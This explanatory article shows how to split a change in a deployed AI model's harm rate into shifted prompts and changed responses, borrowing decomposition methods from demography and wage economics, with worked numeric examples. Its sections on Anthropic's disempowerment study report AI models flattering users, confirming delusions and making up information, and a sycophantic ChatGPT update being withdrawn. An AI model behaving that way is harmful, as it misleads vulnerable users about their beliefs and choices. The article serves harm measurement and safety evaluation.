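# Splitting a change in an AI model's harm rate into shifted prompts and changed responses

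## Why does a change in a harm rate not show that the model changed?

The harm rate of a deployed AI model is the share of its outputs that a stated grading procedure labels harmful. It depends on both what people ask and how the model answers, so it can rise or fall even if the model doesn't change. Economists handle the same problem in wages and prices with counterfactual decompositions, which estimate what a rate would have been if only one of the two factors had changed.

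Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied a large real example in January 2026. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chat service. It looked for "disempowerment potential": signs that a conversation could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, a user going through a difficult time might ask whether their partner is manipulative, and the model might agree without question. The word "potential" matters because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

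Severe cases were rare. The commonest kind, in which the model confirms a delusion or makes up information, turned up in 0.076% of conversations. But the rate varied enormously by topic. Counting moderate and severe cases together, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed disempowerment potential, and roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. In software development the figure was below 1%, and software made up about 40% of all traffic. (Anthropic's own summary of the study charts relationships a little higher, at about 9.5%, and software near zero.)

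### The parts of a harm rate

The prompt population is the distribution of inputs that a deployed model receives in a given period or setting. "Prompt" here means the whole input, including earlier turns of the conversation. The response conditional is the probability distribution of the model's outputs given its input. It is a distribution because language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can get a harmless reply on one try and a harmful one on the next. The grader is the person, classifier or other language model that applies the label.

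With those three pieces the harm rate is an average over prompts of the chance of a harmful output given the prompt:

R(model, population) = Σₓ p(x) · h(x)

Here p(x) is the share of prompts that are x, and h(x) is the probability that the model's answer to x is labeled harmful. h(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers to x that the grader would label harmful. Users determine p, and the model determines h as long as the grader is fixed. A change in R could come from a change in p, a change in h, or large changes in both that partly offset each other.

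Studies count harm in different units. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give rates for OpenAI's models per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply from the model. For instance, they report that GPT-5.4 produced harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 turns. Sharma and colleagues count whole conversations, so their percentages can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures.

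Two Claude models graded the conversations. The smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine debugging, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated those on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's. A grader that makes errors, or that changes between two periods, can change the measured harm rate even if the model being graded stays the same.

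The word "model" in the formula also covers more than the weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training. It includes the serving environment, which is everything besides the weights and the conversation that shapes an output, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation), tools, memory, filters, sampling settings and the routing that decides which model answers. In the week that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 62% of conversations, Haiku 4.5 about 22% and Opus 4.5 about 13%, so their figures are rates for the whole service, not for a single model. If more traffic had gone to Haiku, the rate might have changed with every model's weights unchanged.

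Training changes a model's weights. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples or against a score for good answers. That score often comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences, and it can reward agreement and flattery over accuracy.

### Moving five points of traffic

Suppose 5% of Claude.ai conversations shift from software to relationships, while the model and its serving environment stay fixed. For those conversations, the chance of showing moderate or severe disempowerment potential rises from 0–1% to about 8%. The overall rate therefore rises by between 0.05 × (8% − 1%) = 0.35 and 0.05 × 8% = 0.40 percentage points, or 350 to 400 more flagged conversations in every 100,000.

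Sharma and colleagues count 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, 7,883 for distorted value judgments and 13,172 for distorted actions. If the three groups overlapped as much as possible, 13,172 conversations were affected, or 0.88% of the sample. If they didn't overlap, the total is 28,255, or 1.88%. The shift would therefore raise the overall starting rate by between a fifth and nearly a half.

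The calculation is simplified. It assumes that the newcomers to relationship chat are average for that topic, but they may be milder cases. The topic labels also overlap, since the shares in Anthropic's chart add up to well over 100%, and a conversation about building a dating app could plausibly carry two labels. Still, the order of magnitude is probably right, because one topic is at least eight times as risky as another.

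The overall rate can rise even when a new model is safer on every topic, so someone who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that the new model was worse. If the five points move as before and the new model is a tenth less likely to produce a flagged conversation on each topic, the overall rate still rises from 0.88% to about 1.15% if the low starting figure is right, and from 1.88% to about 2.0% if the high one is.

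A harm rate can also rise because safe traffic leaves. If ten of every hundred conversations are coding sessions that move to another product, and almost none of them were flagged, the flagged share of the remaining conversations rises by about a ninth, even though the number of flagged conversations barely changes. Anthropic (2026), in its March report on how people use Claude, found a similar shift, with coding tasks moving from Claude.ai to its API, the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software.

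That report also shows that a five-point shift is modest. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes these changes partly to a wave of casual new users and partly to students being on winter break. Some of the growth in personal use was in low-risk topics, such as sports, product comparisons and home maintenance.

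The swing within a single week is larger still. According to the June edition from Anthropic (2026), personal use rises from around 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask less for marketing copy and slide decks and more for emotional support and medical advice. The harm rate may well differ between a Tuesday and the following Saturday even if the model is the same. Sharma and colleagues sampled a whole week, which accounts for the weekly cycle but not for longer ones.

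These usage figures don't include harm rates. Williams and colleagues measured harm rates over time for twenty categories of misbehavior in ChatGPT, including how much each rate varied from week to week while the same model was deployed. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although for the categories that moved most, the change between models was larger. Some of the weekly variation may come from the serving environment, because OpenAI updated system prompts during that time. But Williams and colleagues also list many reasons for users' prompts to shift, including world events, the seasons, new third-party tools and new applications.

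### The rise in the feedback data

Sharma and colleagues also asked whether disempowerment potential was becoming more common. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so they used conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. They used the same classifiers to grade 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025.

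The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of user vulnerability, such as acute distress or a recent upheaval in the user's life, rose more steeply than the other accompanying risk factors. Moderate vulnerability alone appeared in about 4% of rated conversations by November 2025.

The data partly support the idea that a shift in topics raised the harm rate. All six of the riskiest topics took up a growing share of the feedback, while software development's share shrank. But the rate within those topics also rose, so the changing mix of topics cannot explain the whole rise.

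The remainder need not come from a change in the model, because the prompts within a topic can also change. A label like "personal relationships" covers both a request for an anniversary gift idea and a message from someone who believes their family is spying on them. If the second kind became more common, the harm rate within the topic would rise even if the model answered both kinds as before. The growth in vulnerability suggests this kind of shift. Sharma and colleagues offer several possible explanations for that growth, including that users became more comfortable disclosing their troubles or that more vulnerable people started giving feedback. They think it less likely that people's lives had become harder.

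The reason to suspect the model is that the increase roughly coincides with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the increase unfolded over several months, and a new model acting alone should have produced a sudden jump on release day. The paper takes this as a sign that the releases cannot be the full explanation. This is reasonable but not decisive, since the rise would also be gradual if users switched to the new models gradually. The paper also raises the possibility that a new release changes who uses Claude and how they behave with it, which doesn't fit neatly under either changed responses or shifted prompts.

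The most common route to distorted beliefs in the December sample was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic says its models have become less sycophantic from one generation to the next. If so, at least part of the model's contribution was shrinking while the measured rate rose.

Feedback also comes from a self-selected minority of users, who probably click a thumb more often when a conversation went notably well or notably badly. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models improve, fewer people have basic failures to complain about, so conversations about personal matters make up more of the remaining feedback. The mix of feedback would then shift even if general traffic did not. Thumbs-up clicks rose from 75.7% of the total in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Better answers or different raters could explain the rise. Anthropic writes in its summary that "we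 can't pinpoint why" the overall trend occurred, and this evidence isn't enough to identify the cause.

### What a developer should do about it

A change in a harm rate can combine two effects that need different remedies. The composition effect is the part of the change that comes from a shift in the prompts, with the model held fixed. The response effect is the part that comes from a change in how the model responds to a given prompt, with the mix of prompts held fixed.

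A response effect calls for working on the model or withdrawing it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic (covered on Simon Willison's weblog). Anthropic has instead worked on its models. Its study of people who ask Claude for personal guidance found sycophancy in 9% of such conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic prepared training data on guidance for its next models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, with improvements in other areas too.

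Rolling back a model does not undo a composition effect, because the old model would face the same new users and questions and might handle them worse. Adding protections where the new use occurs does help. For disempowerment, that could mean safeguards that track a user over time, since Anthropic says its current ones work mainly on single exchanges and may miss a pattern that builds up across many. Anthropic also recommends teaching users to notice when they are handing over their judgment, and doubts that changes to the model will be enough.

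Misreading a falling rate does as much harm as misreading a rising one, and is less likely to attract attention. For example, a developer might deploy a round of safety training just as students come back from their holidays. Coursework then takes up a larger share of the traffic and personal conversations a smaller one, so the harm rate drops. The developer credits the training and repeats it, but the rate rises again at the next school break.

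A composition effect does not mean the model's behavior is acceptable. If 8% of relationship conversations carry this kind of risk, that is how the model behaves with those users, and better training could lower the rate whether or not the number of such users has recently grown. The split identifies what changed between two periods, but the easiest way to reduce harm may be to change something else.

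Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues expect disempowerment potential to differ across AI providers because models respond differently to identical requests and also attract different users. A company whose customers mostly write code could publish a very low harm rate even if its model would respond badly to questions about marriage.

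## How does a counterfactual decomposition split the change?

To separate the composition effect from the response effect, a developer needs a harm rate that never occurred in deployment, either the old model's rate on the new prompts or the new model's rate on the old prompts. Demographers and economists have used counterfactual rates like these since the 1950s, and their formulas apply to language models almost unchanged. However, the two counterfactual rates can lead to different conclusions, even about whether the new model is safer than the old one.

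### From death rates to wages

One city can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. Demographers used to adjust for age by standardization, applying each city's death rate at every age to one shared age structure. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa divided the difference between two rates into parts that add up to it exactly. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, point out that her method needs only each category's share of people and its rate. An AI company could therefore publish a split of the change in its harm rate without releasing any conversations.

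The economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a version for average wages in 1973. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, used it to estimate how much discrimination lowered women's pay in the United States. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, as economists now call it, starts with two regressions, one for men and one for women. They estimate how much pay goes with each year of experience, each level of schooling and so on. If X̄ stands for a group's average characteristics and β for the pay attached to each of them, the gap in average wages is

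X̄(men)·β(men) − X̄(women)·β(women) = [X̄(men) − X̄(women)]·β(men) + X̄(women)·[β(men) − β(women)]

The first term on the right is the part of the gap due to men and women having different characteristics, measured on the men's pay scale. The second is the part due to the difference between the pay scales. Both terms contain X̄(women)·β(men), the average wage women would earn if employers paid them on the men's scale. One term subtracts this counterfactual wage and the other adds it, so it cancels out.

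*Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) works through the pay gap between men and women in a US survey from 2000. Men's average log wage was 0.233 higher, so they earned roughly a quarter more. Differences in characteristics account for 0.197 of that, mainly because men had more work experience, and the remaining 0.036 comes from the pay scales. Oaxaca interpreted this kind of remainder as discrimination. Economists also call it the "unexplained" part, which is safer because it includes the effect of anything the survey didn't record.

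When US wage inequality began to grow in the late 1970s, comparing average wages was no longer enough. In 1996 DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux extended the method to whole distributions by reweighting the workers in one group so that their characteristics matched the other group's. The 2010 survey by Fortin and colleagues brought these methods together and set out the assumptions each one requires.

Harm rates fit Kitagawa's case. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that when the outcome is yes or no and the characteristics are categories, the regression version can reproduce Kitagawa's result exactly. Each β is then the rate in one category, such as the harm rate for one kind of prompt.

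### A worked example

Write R(old, new) for the harm rate of the old model on the new prompt population. The general formula is then

R(new, new) − R(old, old) = [R(old, new) − R(old, old)] + [R(new, new) − R(old, new)]

The first bracket gives the composition effect because only the prompts differ within it, and the second gives the response effect because only the model differs.

Suppose a chat service receives three kinds of prompt and replaces its model just as its users change. The numbers below are invented, and the harm rates are per 100,000 assistant turns.

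| Kind of prompt | Share before | Share after | Old model's harm rate | New model's harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 70% | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Personal advice | 25% | 40% | 60 | 50 |
| Role-play | 5% | 10% | 400 | 480 |

Each overall rate is an average of one model's three harm rates, weighted by the shares from one period. For the old model on the new prompts, that is 0.50 × 10 + 0.40 × 60 + 0.10 × 400 = 69. The other three work the same way:

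| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 42 | 69 |
| New model | 40 | 70.5 |

The service's own logs show only that the harm rate rose by 28.5, from 42 to 70.5. The formula splits this increase into a composition effect of 69 − 42 = 27 and a response effect of 70.5 − 69 = 1.5. Nearly all of the increase came from the change in prompts, though the new model's responses also raised the harm rate slightly.

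But the calculation can also run through the other counterfactual rate, by changing the model first and the prompts second:

R(new, new) − R(old, old) = [R(new, old) − R(old, old)] + [R(new, new) − R(new, old)]

Now the response effect is 40 − 42 = −2 and the composition effect is 70.5 − 40 = 30.5. The shift in prompts raised the harm rate by more than the total increase of 28.5, while the new model's responses lowered it slightly.

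Both calculations are correct. The new model is safer than the old one on work and advice but more harmful in role-play, so whether it is safer overall depends on role-play's share of the traffic. On the old prompts, its improvements on work and advice remove 6 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns, and its more harmful role-play responses add 4. On the new prompts, the improvements remove 6.5, but the role-play responses add 8 because role-play's share of the traffic has doubled. If the mix of prompts moved steadily from the old shares to the new ones, the new model would become more harmful than the old one when role-play reached about 7.9% of traffic.

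This kind of reversal can only happen when the new model's harm rate is lower in some categories and higher in others. The response effect is an average of the changes in each category's harm rate, so if every category improves, the effect is negative whatever the mix of prompts. The order makes no difference if only the model or only the mix changed. The response effect is zero in both orders if the model stayed the same, and the composition effect is zero in both orders if the mix stayed the same.

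### Which order to use

Economists call the dependence on order the index number problem. Fortin and colleagues treat it as a question of which counterfactual is meaningful, and write that "there will be no right answer". That is true in general, but a developer usually has a particular decision to make, and that decision often determines which counterfactual to use.

If the developer is considering a return to the old model, the relevant users are its current ones. On their prompts, the new model produces 70.5 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns and the old model would produce 69, so going back would prevent 1.5 per 100,000. Program evaluators call this difference the average effect on the treated, which here means the effect of the new model on the prompts it actually received.

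A test before release, however, has to use past prompts. It would compare 40 with 42 and show that the new model is safer. That result correctly describes what the release would have done if people had kept asking the same things, but it is a poor forecast here because their prompts changed.

The two composition effects also have different uses. If the developer had kept the old model, the new prompts would have raised the rate by 27. With the new model, they raise it by 30.5, and that is the figure to use when deciding how much effort to put into protections for the growing kinds of prompt.

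In other fields, it is less clear which group to start from. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, consider two hospitals with different death rates and find no reason to start from one hospital's patients rather than the other's. To see how often the choice matters, they compared deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of a dataset of intensive-care patients. With linear regression, switching the starting group changed the sign of at least one part of the split in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, this happened in 76 subsets.

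Some of these reversals are probably noise. Only two of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level. In the subset that the paper examines most closely, patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Differences in condition on admission added 2.1 points to this gap when the calculation used the relationship between condition and death found in women, and subtracted 0.7 points when it used the relationship found in men. But the 0.7-point reduction and the whole 3.5-point gap are both well within the margin of error, so it would be fairer to say that the finding disappears than that it reverses.

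More data would not remove the problem, though. Quintero and colleagues prove that the sign can change even without sampling error, as it does in the chat example. They recommend always reporting both orders. The higher count for the more flexible models is also a concern for language models, because a few categories and a straight line are unlikely to describe how harm depends on a prompt.

### The interaction and the average

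One way to avoid choosing an order is to measure both effects from the same starting point, the old model on the old prompts. Changing only the prompts raises the rate by 27, and changing only the model lowers it by 2. These effects add up to an increase of 25, but the rate rose by 28.5. The remaining 3.5 is the interaction, which exists only because the prompts and the model both changed.

It is also the gap between the two response effects, 1.5 − (−2), and between the two composition effects, 30.5 − 27. To calculate it directly, multiply each category's change in share by its change in harm rate and add up the results:

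(−0.20 × −5) + (0.15 × −10) + (0.05 × 80) = 1 − 1.5 + 4 = 3.5

Most of the interaction comes from role-play, where traffic grew and the new model is worse. Kitagawa gave versions with and without an interaction term, and the "three-fold" Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition used in economics also includes one. Keeping the interaction separate is the most complete way to report the change, but it leaves 3.5 harmful outputs attributed to neither the users nor the model.

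A common alternative is to average the two orders. This gives the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join the game. Here the players are the new prompts and the new model. The composition effect becomes (27 + 30.5) / 2 = 28.75 and the response effect becomes (1.5 − 2) / 2 = −0.25, which again add up to 28.5. Each effect includes half of the interaction.

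Kitagawa's two-part formula of 1955 produces the same numbers by another route. It multiplies each change in share by the average of the two models' harm rates, and each change in harm rate by the average of the two shares:

Composition: (−0.20 × 7.5) + (0.15 × 55) + (0.05 × 440) = 28.75

Response: (0.60 × −5) + (0.325 × −10) + (0.075 × 80) = −0.25

The average treats both periods alike, and its two effects add up to the whole change, so it is convenient for summarizing many changes at once. It works well when the two orders roughly agree. When they give response effects with opposite signs, the average hides the fact that the new model is more harmful on some kinds of prompt and less harmful on others. The new model in the example produces 80 more harmful outputs per 100,000 turns of role-play, which a developer deciding whether to withdraw it would want to know. Yet its average response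 effect is −0.25, the same as that of a model that barely changed, producing 0.25 fewer harmful outputs per 100,000 turns on every kind of prompt.

Quintero and colleagues make the same objection to Shapley averaging, that a small average can come from two small effects or from two large ones that cancel out. They also doubt that any other blend of the two groups would be less arbitrary. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists several blends that economists have proposed, including weighting each group by its size and fitting one regression to both groups. In the chat example, weighting by size would make the sign of the response effect depend on how much traffic each period had. The effect would be about −1.1 if the new period had three times as much traffic as the old one, and about +0.6 if it had a third as much.

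The choice also matters in the wage data. In the survey from 2000, the part of the gap left to the pay scales is 0.036, or about 15% of the total, when the calculation uses the men's scale. It is 0.092, or about 40%, with a single scale for everyone plus a separate term for being a woman. The simplest protection is to publish all four harm rates so that readers can calculate whichever version they need.

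### Accounting and causation

The two parts add up to the total change whatever value is used for the counterfactual rate, R(old, new). If a faulty estimate had put it at 50 instead of 69, the composition effect would have been 8 and the response effect 20.5, which still sum to 28.5. So the fact that the parts add up is no evidence that the split is right. That depends on how accurately the counterfactual rate is estimated.

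An accounting split can still be useful because, as Fortin and colleagues say, decompositions show which factors are large enough to be worth investigating, even though they may not explain how those factors work. For example, if a growing share of role-play prompts accounts for most of a rise in the harm rate, a developer can investigate role-play first.

Concluding that the new model caused the response effect requires further assumptions. Fortin and colleagues show that the split isolates the difference between two pay scales if ignorability and overlap hold and if paying one group on another scale would not alter the scales themselves. The last assumption is often doubtful in economics. If unions disappeared, non-union workers' wages would probably change too, so today's non-union wages are a poor guide to wages in a world without unions. For language models, the nearest equivalent problem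 is a new model that changes what people ask.

A small departure from the assumptions can reverse the sign of the response effect. Suppose users asking for advice were more distressed in the second period, and the old model would have produced 70 harmful outputs per 100,000 on their prompts instead of 60. The true R(old, new) is then 73 instead of 69, which changes the response effect on the new prompts from +1.5 to −2.5. An analyst who recorded only the three kinds of prompt would wrongly attribute to the new model an increase caused by the change in users.

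A causal interpretation is easier to justify for AI models than for wages in one respect. Fortin and colleagues doubt that the unexplained part of a gender pay gap can count as a causal effect, partly because nobody can assign a worker's sex. But a developer chooses which model to deploy. The developer can also run the old model on new prompts, while economists can't observe what the workers of 2000 would have earned in 1980.

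### Related work on language models

As of December 2026, no published paper appears to apply Kitagawa's method or the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition by name to a language model's harm rate, though some recent papers do related things.

The closest example is Han (2026), *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Han fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter and plainer Korean, then tested it on questions about social groups that don't contain enough information for an answer, so the right response is to say that the answer is unknown. A model can give stereotyped answers more often either because it answers more often when it should abstain, or because a larger share of its answers are stereotyped. The overall rate of stereotyped answers is the rate at which the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are stereotyped.

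Han trained the model three times on responses in the new style and three times on the original, longer responses to the same prompts. On average, training on the new style raised the share of questions the model answered by 0.82 percentage points, while the control training on the original responses lowered it by 1.53 points. Almost all of the rise in stereotyped output came from the model answering more often.

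Every version of the model got the same questions, so there was no composition effect. Han divided the response effect into two parts. Han calls the split an exact algebraic identity and says that only the allocation between the parts is an empirical finding. The part for stereotyped content was small, but Han doesn't conclude that the model's underlying preferences stayed the same, because the training also changed which questions the model answered.

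*SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms in language models, gave the same set of prompts to several models. The choice of prompt accounted for 25.8% of the variance in a harm score, and the choice of model for 13.9%. These figures suggest that shifts in prompts could matter a great deal, but they can't be used as a composition effect and a response effect. They measure how much scores vary across a fixed test, not how much a service's prompts or model changed between two dates.

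### From a rate to a distribution of severity

A harm rate counts a rude remark and instructions for suicide as one harmful output each. If the grader also records severity, as Sharma and colleagues did with their four-step scale, the same method can split a change in the whole distribution of severity. The reason for doing so is much the same as for wages. *Decomposing Wage Distributions Using Recentered Influence Function Regressions* (Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, 2018) studied US men's wages between the late 1980s and the mid-2010s. Inequality grew in the upper half of the distribution and shrank in the lower half during that period, and an average would not have shown either change.

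Let F(old, new) be the distribution of severity that the old model would produce on the new prompts, and let ν be any summary of a distribution, such as its mean, its 99th percentile or the share of outputs above some level. The formula becomes

ν[F(new, new)] − ν[F(old, old)] = {ν[F(old, new)] − ν[F(old, old)]} + {ν[F(new, new)] − ν[F(old, new)]}

The easiest way to use a severity scale is to pick a level and calculate the share of outputs at or above it. That share is an ordinary rate, so the earlier calculation applies unchanged, and repeating it at each level covers the whole scale.

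In the chat example, suppose that a tenth of the old model's harmful outputs are severe for every kind of prompt. The same is true of the new model on work and advice, but in role-play a fifth of its harmful outputs are severe. The rates of severe harm per 100,000 turns are then:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| New model | 6.4 | 11.85 |

The response effect for severe harm is +4.95 on the new prompts and +2.2 on the old ones. For milder harm, it is −3.45 and −4.2. The sign of each effect no longer depends on the order. The new model produces less mild harm and more severe harm, and these changes almost cancelled out in the overall rate. A developer who looked only at the Shapley average of −0.25 would have missed both.

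The method also works for summaries that aren't simple rates, such as the share of harmful outputs that are severe. For the old model, this share is 10% on both the old and the new prompts. For the new model, it is 16% on the old prompts and 16.8% on the new ones. If the prompts change first, the composition effect on this share is zero and the whole rise of 6.8 percentage points is a response effect.

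A service's mean severity is the average of the means for each kind of prompt, weighted by each kind's share of prompts, but percentiles don't combine this way. If 95% of prompts always produce a severity score of 10 and the other 5% always produce 90, the service's 90th percentile is 10. The weighted average of the two groups' 90th percentiles would be 14. Fortin and colleagues therefore advise working with proportions first, then reading the percentiles off the complete counterfactual distribution.

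Severe outputs are also rare. At the old model's rate of 6.9 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 turns on the new prompts would contain about seven, and a few more or fewer by chance could considerably change the estimated response effect.

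## How is the counterfactual rate estimated from logged conversations?

The chat example gave the old model's harm rate on each kind of prompt, so calculating R(old, new) took one line of arithmetic. In practice, an analyst starts from logs. If the developer has retired the old model and nobody can run it any more, the analyst has to estimate R(old, new) from each model's graded replies to the prompts of its own period.

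One method weights the old conversations so that together they resemble the new ones. Another uses the old conversations to estimate how harm depends on the prompt, then applies that estimate to the new prompts. A third combines the two. All three depend on the harmful outputs in the logs, which are usually very few.

### Reweighting the old conversations

Role-play made up 5% of the old prompts and 10% of the new ones, so each old role-play turn should count twice. Likewise, each advice turn should count 40/25 = 1.6 times and each work turn 50/70 ≈ 0.714 times. With those weights, the old model's harm rate per 100,000 turns comes to

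(0.70 × 0.714 × 10) + (0.25 × 1.6 × 60) + (0.05 × 2 × 400) = 5 + 24 + 40 = 69

which is the same R(old, new) as before.

Real prompts also differ in language, length, tone and much else. An analyst who sorted them by every combination of these would find most of the combinations empty. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux had the same difficulty with workers, and their answer was to estimate the weights with a statistical model. Fortin and colleagues set out the steps, which carry over to prompts like this:

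1. Pool the prompts from both periods and mark each one as old or new. Describe each prompt by a set of features x, such as topic, length and language, or by an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Leave out the graded replies, because the weights should correct only for differences in what people asked.
2. Train a classifier, such as a logistic regression, to estimate p(x), the probability that a prompt with features x is a new one.
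3. Give each old prompt the weight w(x) = [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] × [n_old / n_new], where n_old and n_new are the numbers of prompts from each period.
4. Multiply each old turn's harm label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) by its weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights.

The formula in step 3 comes from Bayes' rule. The analyst wants to know how much more common x is among the new prompts than among the old ones. If P(x) is the share of the whole pool with features x, then

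P(x | new) = p(x) · P(x) / P(new)

P(x | old) = [1 − p(x)] · P(x) / P(old)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(x):

P(x | new) / P(x | old) = [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] × [P(old) / P(new)]

The last ratio is n_old / n_new. For example, if the analyst collects 200,000 old prompts and 100,000 new ones, each set contains 10,000 role-play prompts. A role-play prompt from the pool is equally likely to be old or new, so p(x) = 0.5 and p(x) / (1 − p(x)) = 1. Multiplying by 200,000 / 100,000 gives the weight of 2. Step 4 would cancel n_old / n_new anyway, but keeping it makes the average weight close to 1, so an average far from 1 is an early sign of a mistake.

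Reweighting requires no harm labels for the new prompts in this calculation, only their features. The weights don't depend on the outcome, so the analyst can use one set for every category of harm. The analyst can also use the same classifier to estimate the other counterfactual, R(new, old), by weighting the new turns by the inverse ratio.

Fortin and colleagues recommend reweighting as the standard method for splitting a change into two parts. They reweighted a sample of American men who worked in 1983–85 to resemble those who worked in 2003–05, and found that changes in the makeup of this workforce accounted for much of the growth in overall wage inequality.

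The method assumes that a change in the recorded features reflects a change in the prompts. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), reweighting estimated a model's performance accurately when less active users became more common in the data, but the error was much larger when a simulated data fault set the activity features to zero in a random half of the rows. Similarly, if a new logging system cut long messages short, the classifier would detect a shift toward short prompts, and the weights would correct for a change in users that never happened.

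### Predicting harm from the prompt

The regression estimator uses the old logs differently. The analyst trains a model g(x) on the old turns to predict the probability of a harmful reply, then averages its predictions over the new prompts:

R(old, new) ≈ (1 / n_new) × Σ g(x), summed over the new prompts

The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition is the special case where g is a linear regression. With only three kinds of prompt, g is the old model's harm rate for each kind, and the average of g over the new prompts is again 69.

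The two estimates agree because regression and reweighting give numerically identical results when both statistical models have a separate parameter for every combination of features, as *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly, 2009) points out. The results differ when the models have to smooth over combinations with little data. Regression then has the advantage that g also shows which prompts the old model handled badly. Regression can also be extended to a severity scale by fitting a separate regression for each level.

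But g is hard to learn when harms are rare. At the old model's rate of 42 per 100,000, a log of 200,000 turns contains about 84 harmful outputs, whereas the classifier for reweighting can learn from hundreds of thousands of old and new prompts.

Harm may also depend on details that the features miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a query, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A regression on topic and length can still estimate the average harm rate correctly if old and new users phrase their prompts similarly, but it is unlikely to predict the rate for any single prompt well.

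### Combining the two

Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, combine regression with reweighting. For a single split between prompts and responses, their estimator is

R(old, new) ≈ [average of g(x) over the new prompts] + [average of w(x) · (y − g(x)) over the old turns]

where y is the harm label. The first part is the regression estimate. The second takes the errors that g made on the old turns, where the analyst can check them, and weights them to represent the new prompts.

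This estimator is doubly robust, meaning that with enough data it approaches the true value if either g or the weights are correct. If g is correct, its errors average zero for every kind of prompt, so the second part also averages zero, whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, the second part removes g's bias from the first part.

Suppose that in the chat example g predicts 300 harmful outputs per 100,000 role-play turns instead of 400. Regression alone then gives 59. Or suppose the classifier fails to tell the periods apart, so every weight is 1 and reweighting alone gives 42, the old rate unchanged. The combined estimator gives:

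| | Correct weights | All weights equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 69 | 69 |
| Role-play predicted at 300 | 69 | 64 |

When both models are wrong, the combined estimate is wrong too. Here it is still closer to 69 than the estimate from either method alone, but that won't always happen. In simulations by Quintas-Martinez and colleagues, the combined estimator matched whichever single method had the correct model. When both models were wrong, its error was about as low as that of the better single method, but clearly higher than when the models were correct.

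In practice, both models will be somewhat wrong. The theory then requires the product of their errors to shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of turns, n, grows. A precise classifier can therefore make up for a crude harm model, a combination that is likely when harms are rare. Double robustness does not protect against influences that neither model includes as features.

Flexible models can also fit the noise in the turns they were trained on. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues therefore advise training on one part of the data and estimating on another. In their study of the gender pay gap, they used 40% of the workers to train the models, 10% to adjust the classifier's probabilities and 50% for the estimates. With prompts, the split should keep all of one user's conversations together. Otherwise, the data used for estimation will contain near-copies of the training data.

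### How precise is the estimate?

Take a harm rate of 40 per 100,000, measured on 200,000 turns. That is 80 harmful outputs. If the turns are independent, the standard error is

√(0.0004 × 0.9996 / 200,000) ≈ 0.000045

or 4.5 per 100,000, so a 95% interval runs from about 31 to 49. Halving its width would take 800,000 turns.

A sample may contain no harmful outputs in rarer categories. When Williams and colleagues compare rates as ratios, they replace a count of K in N turns with (K + ½) / (N + 1) to prevent division by zero. No harmful outputs in 200,000 turns then becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000. This smoothed figure should not be treated as a measurement, because the sample is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per 100,000.

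Weighting makes the estimate less precise, since a few turns now count for more than the rest. The usual summary is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) starts from the variance of a weighted average, which is approximately Σ w²(y − R)² / (Σ w)², where R is the rate. If the squared errors (y − R)² are unrelated to the weights, they can be factored out of the sum as an ordinary variance. The result is the variance of an unweighted average with n_eff in place of n, and n_eff equals n when the weights are equal.

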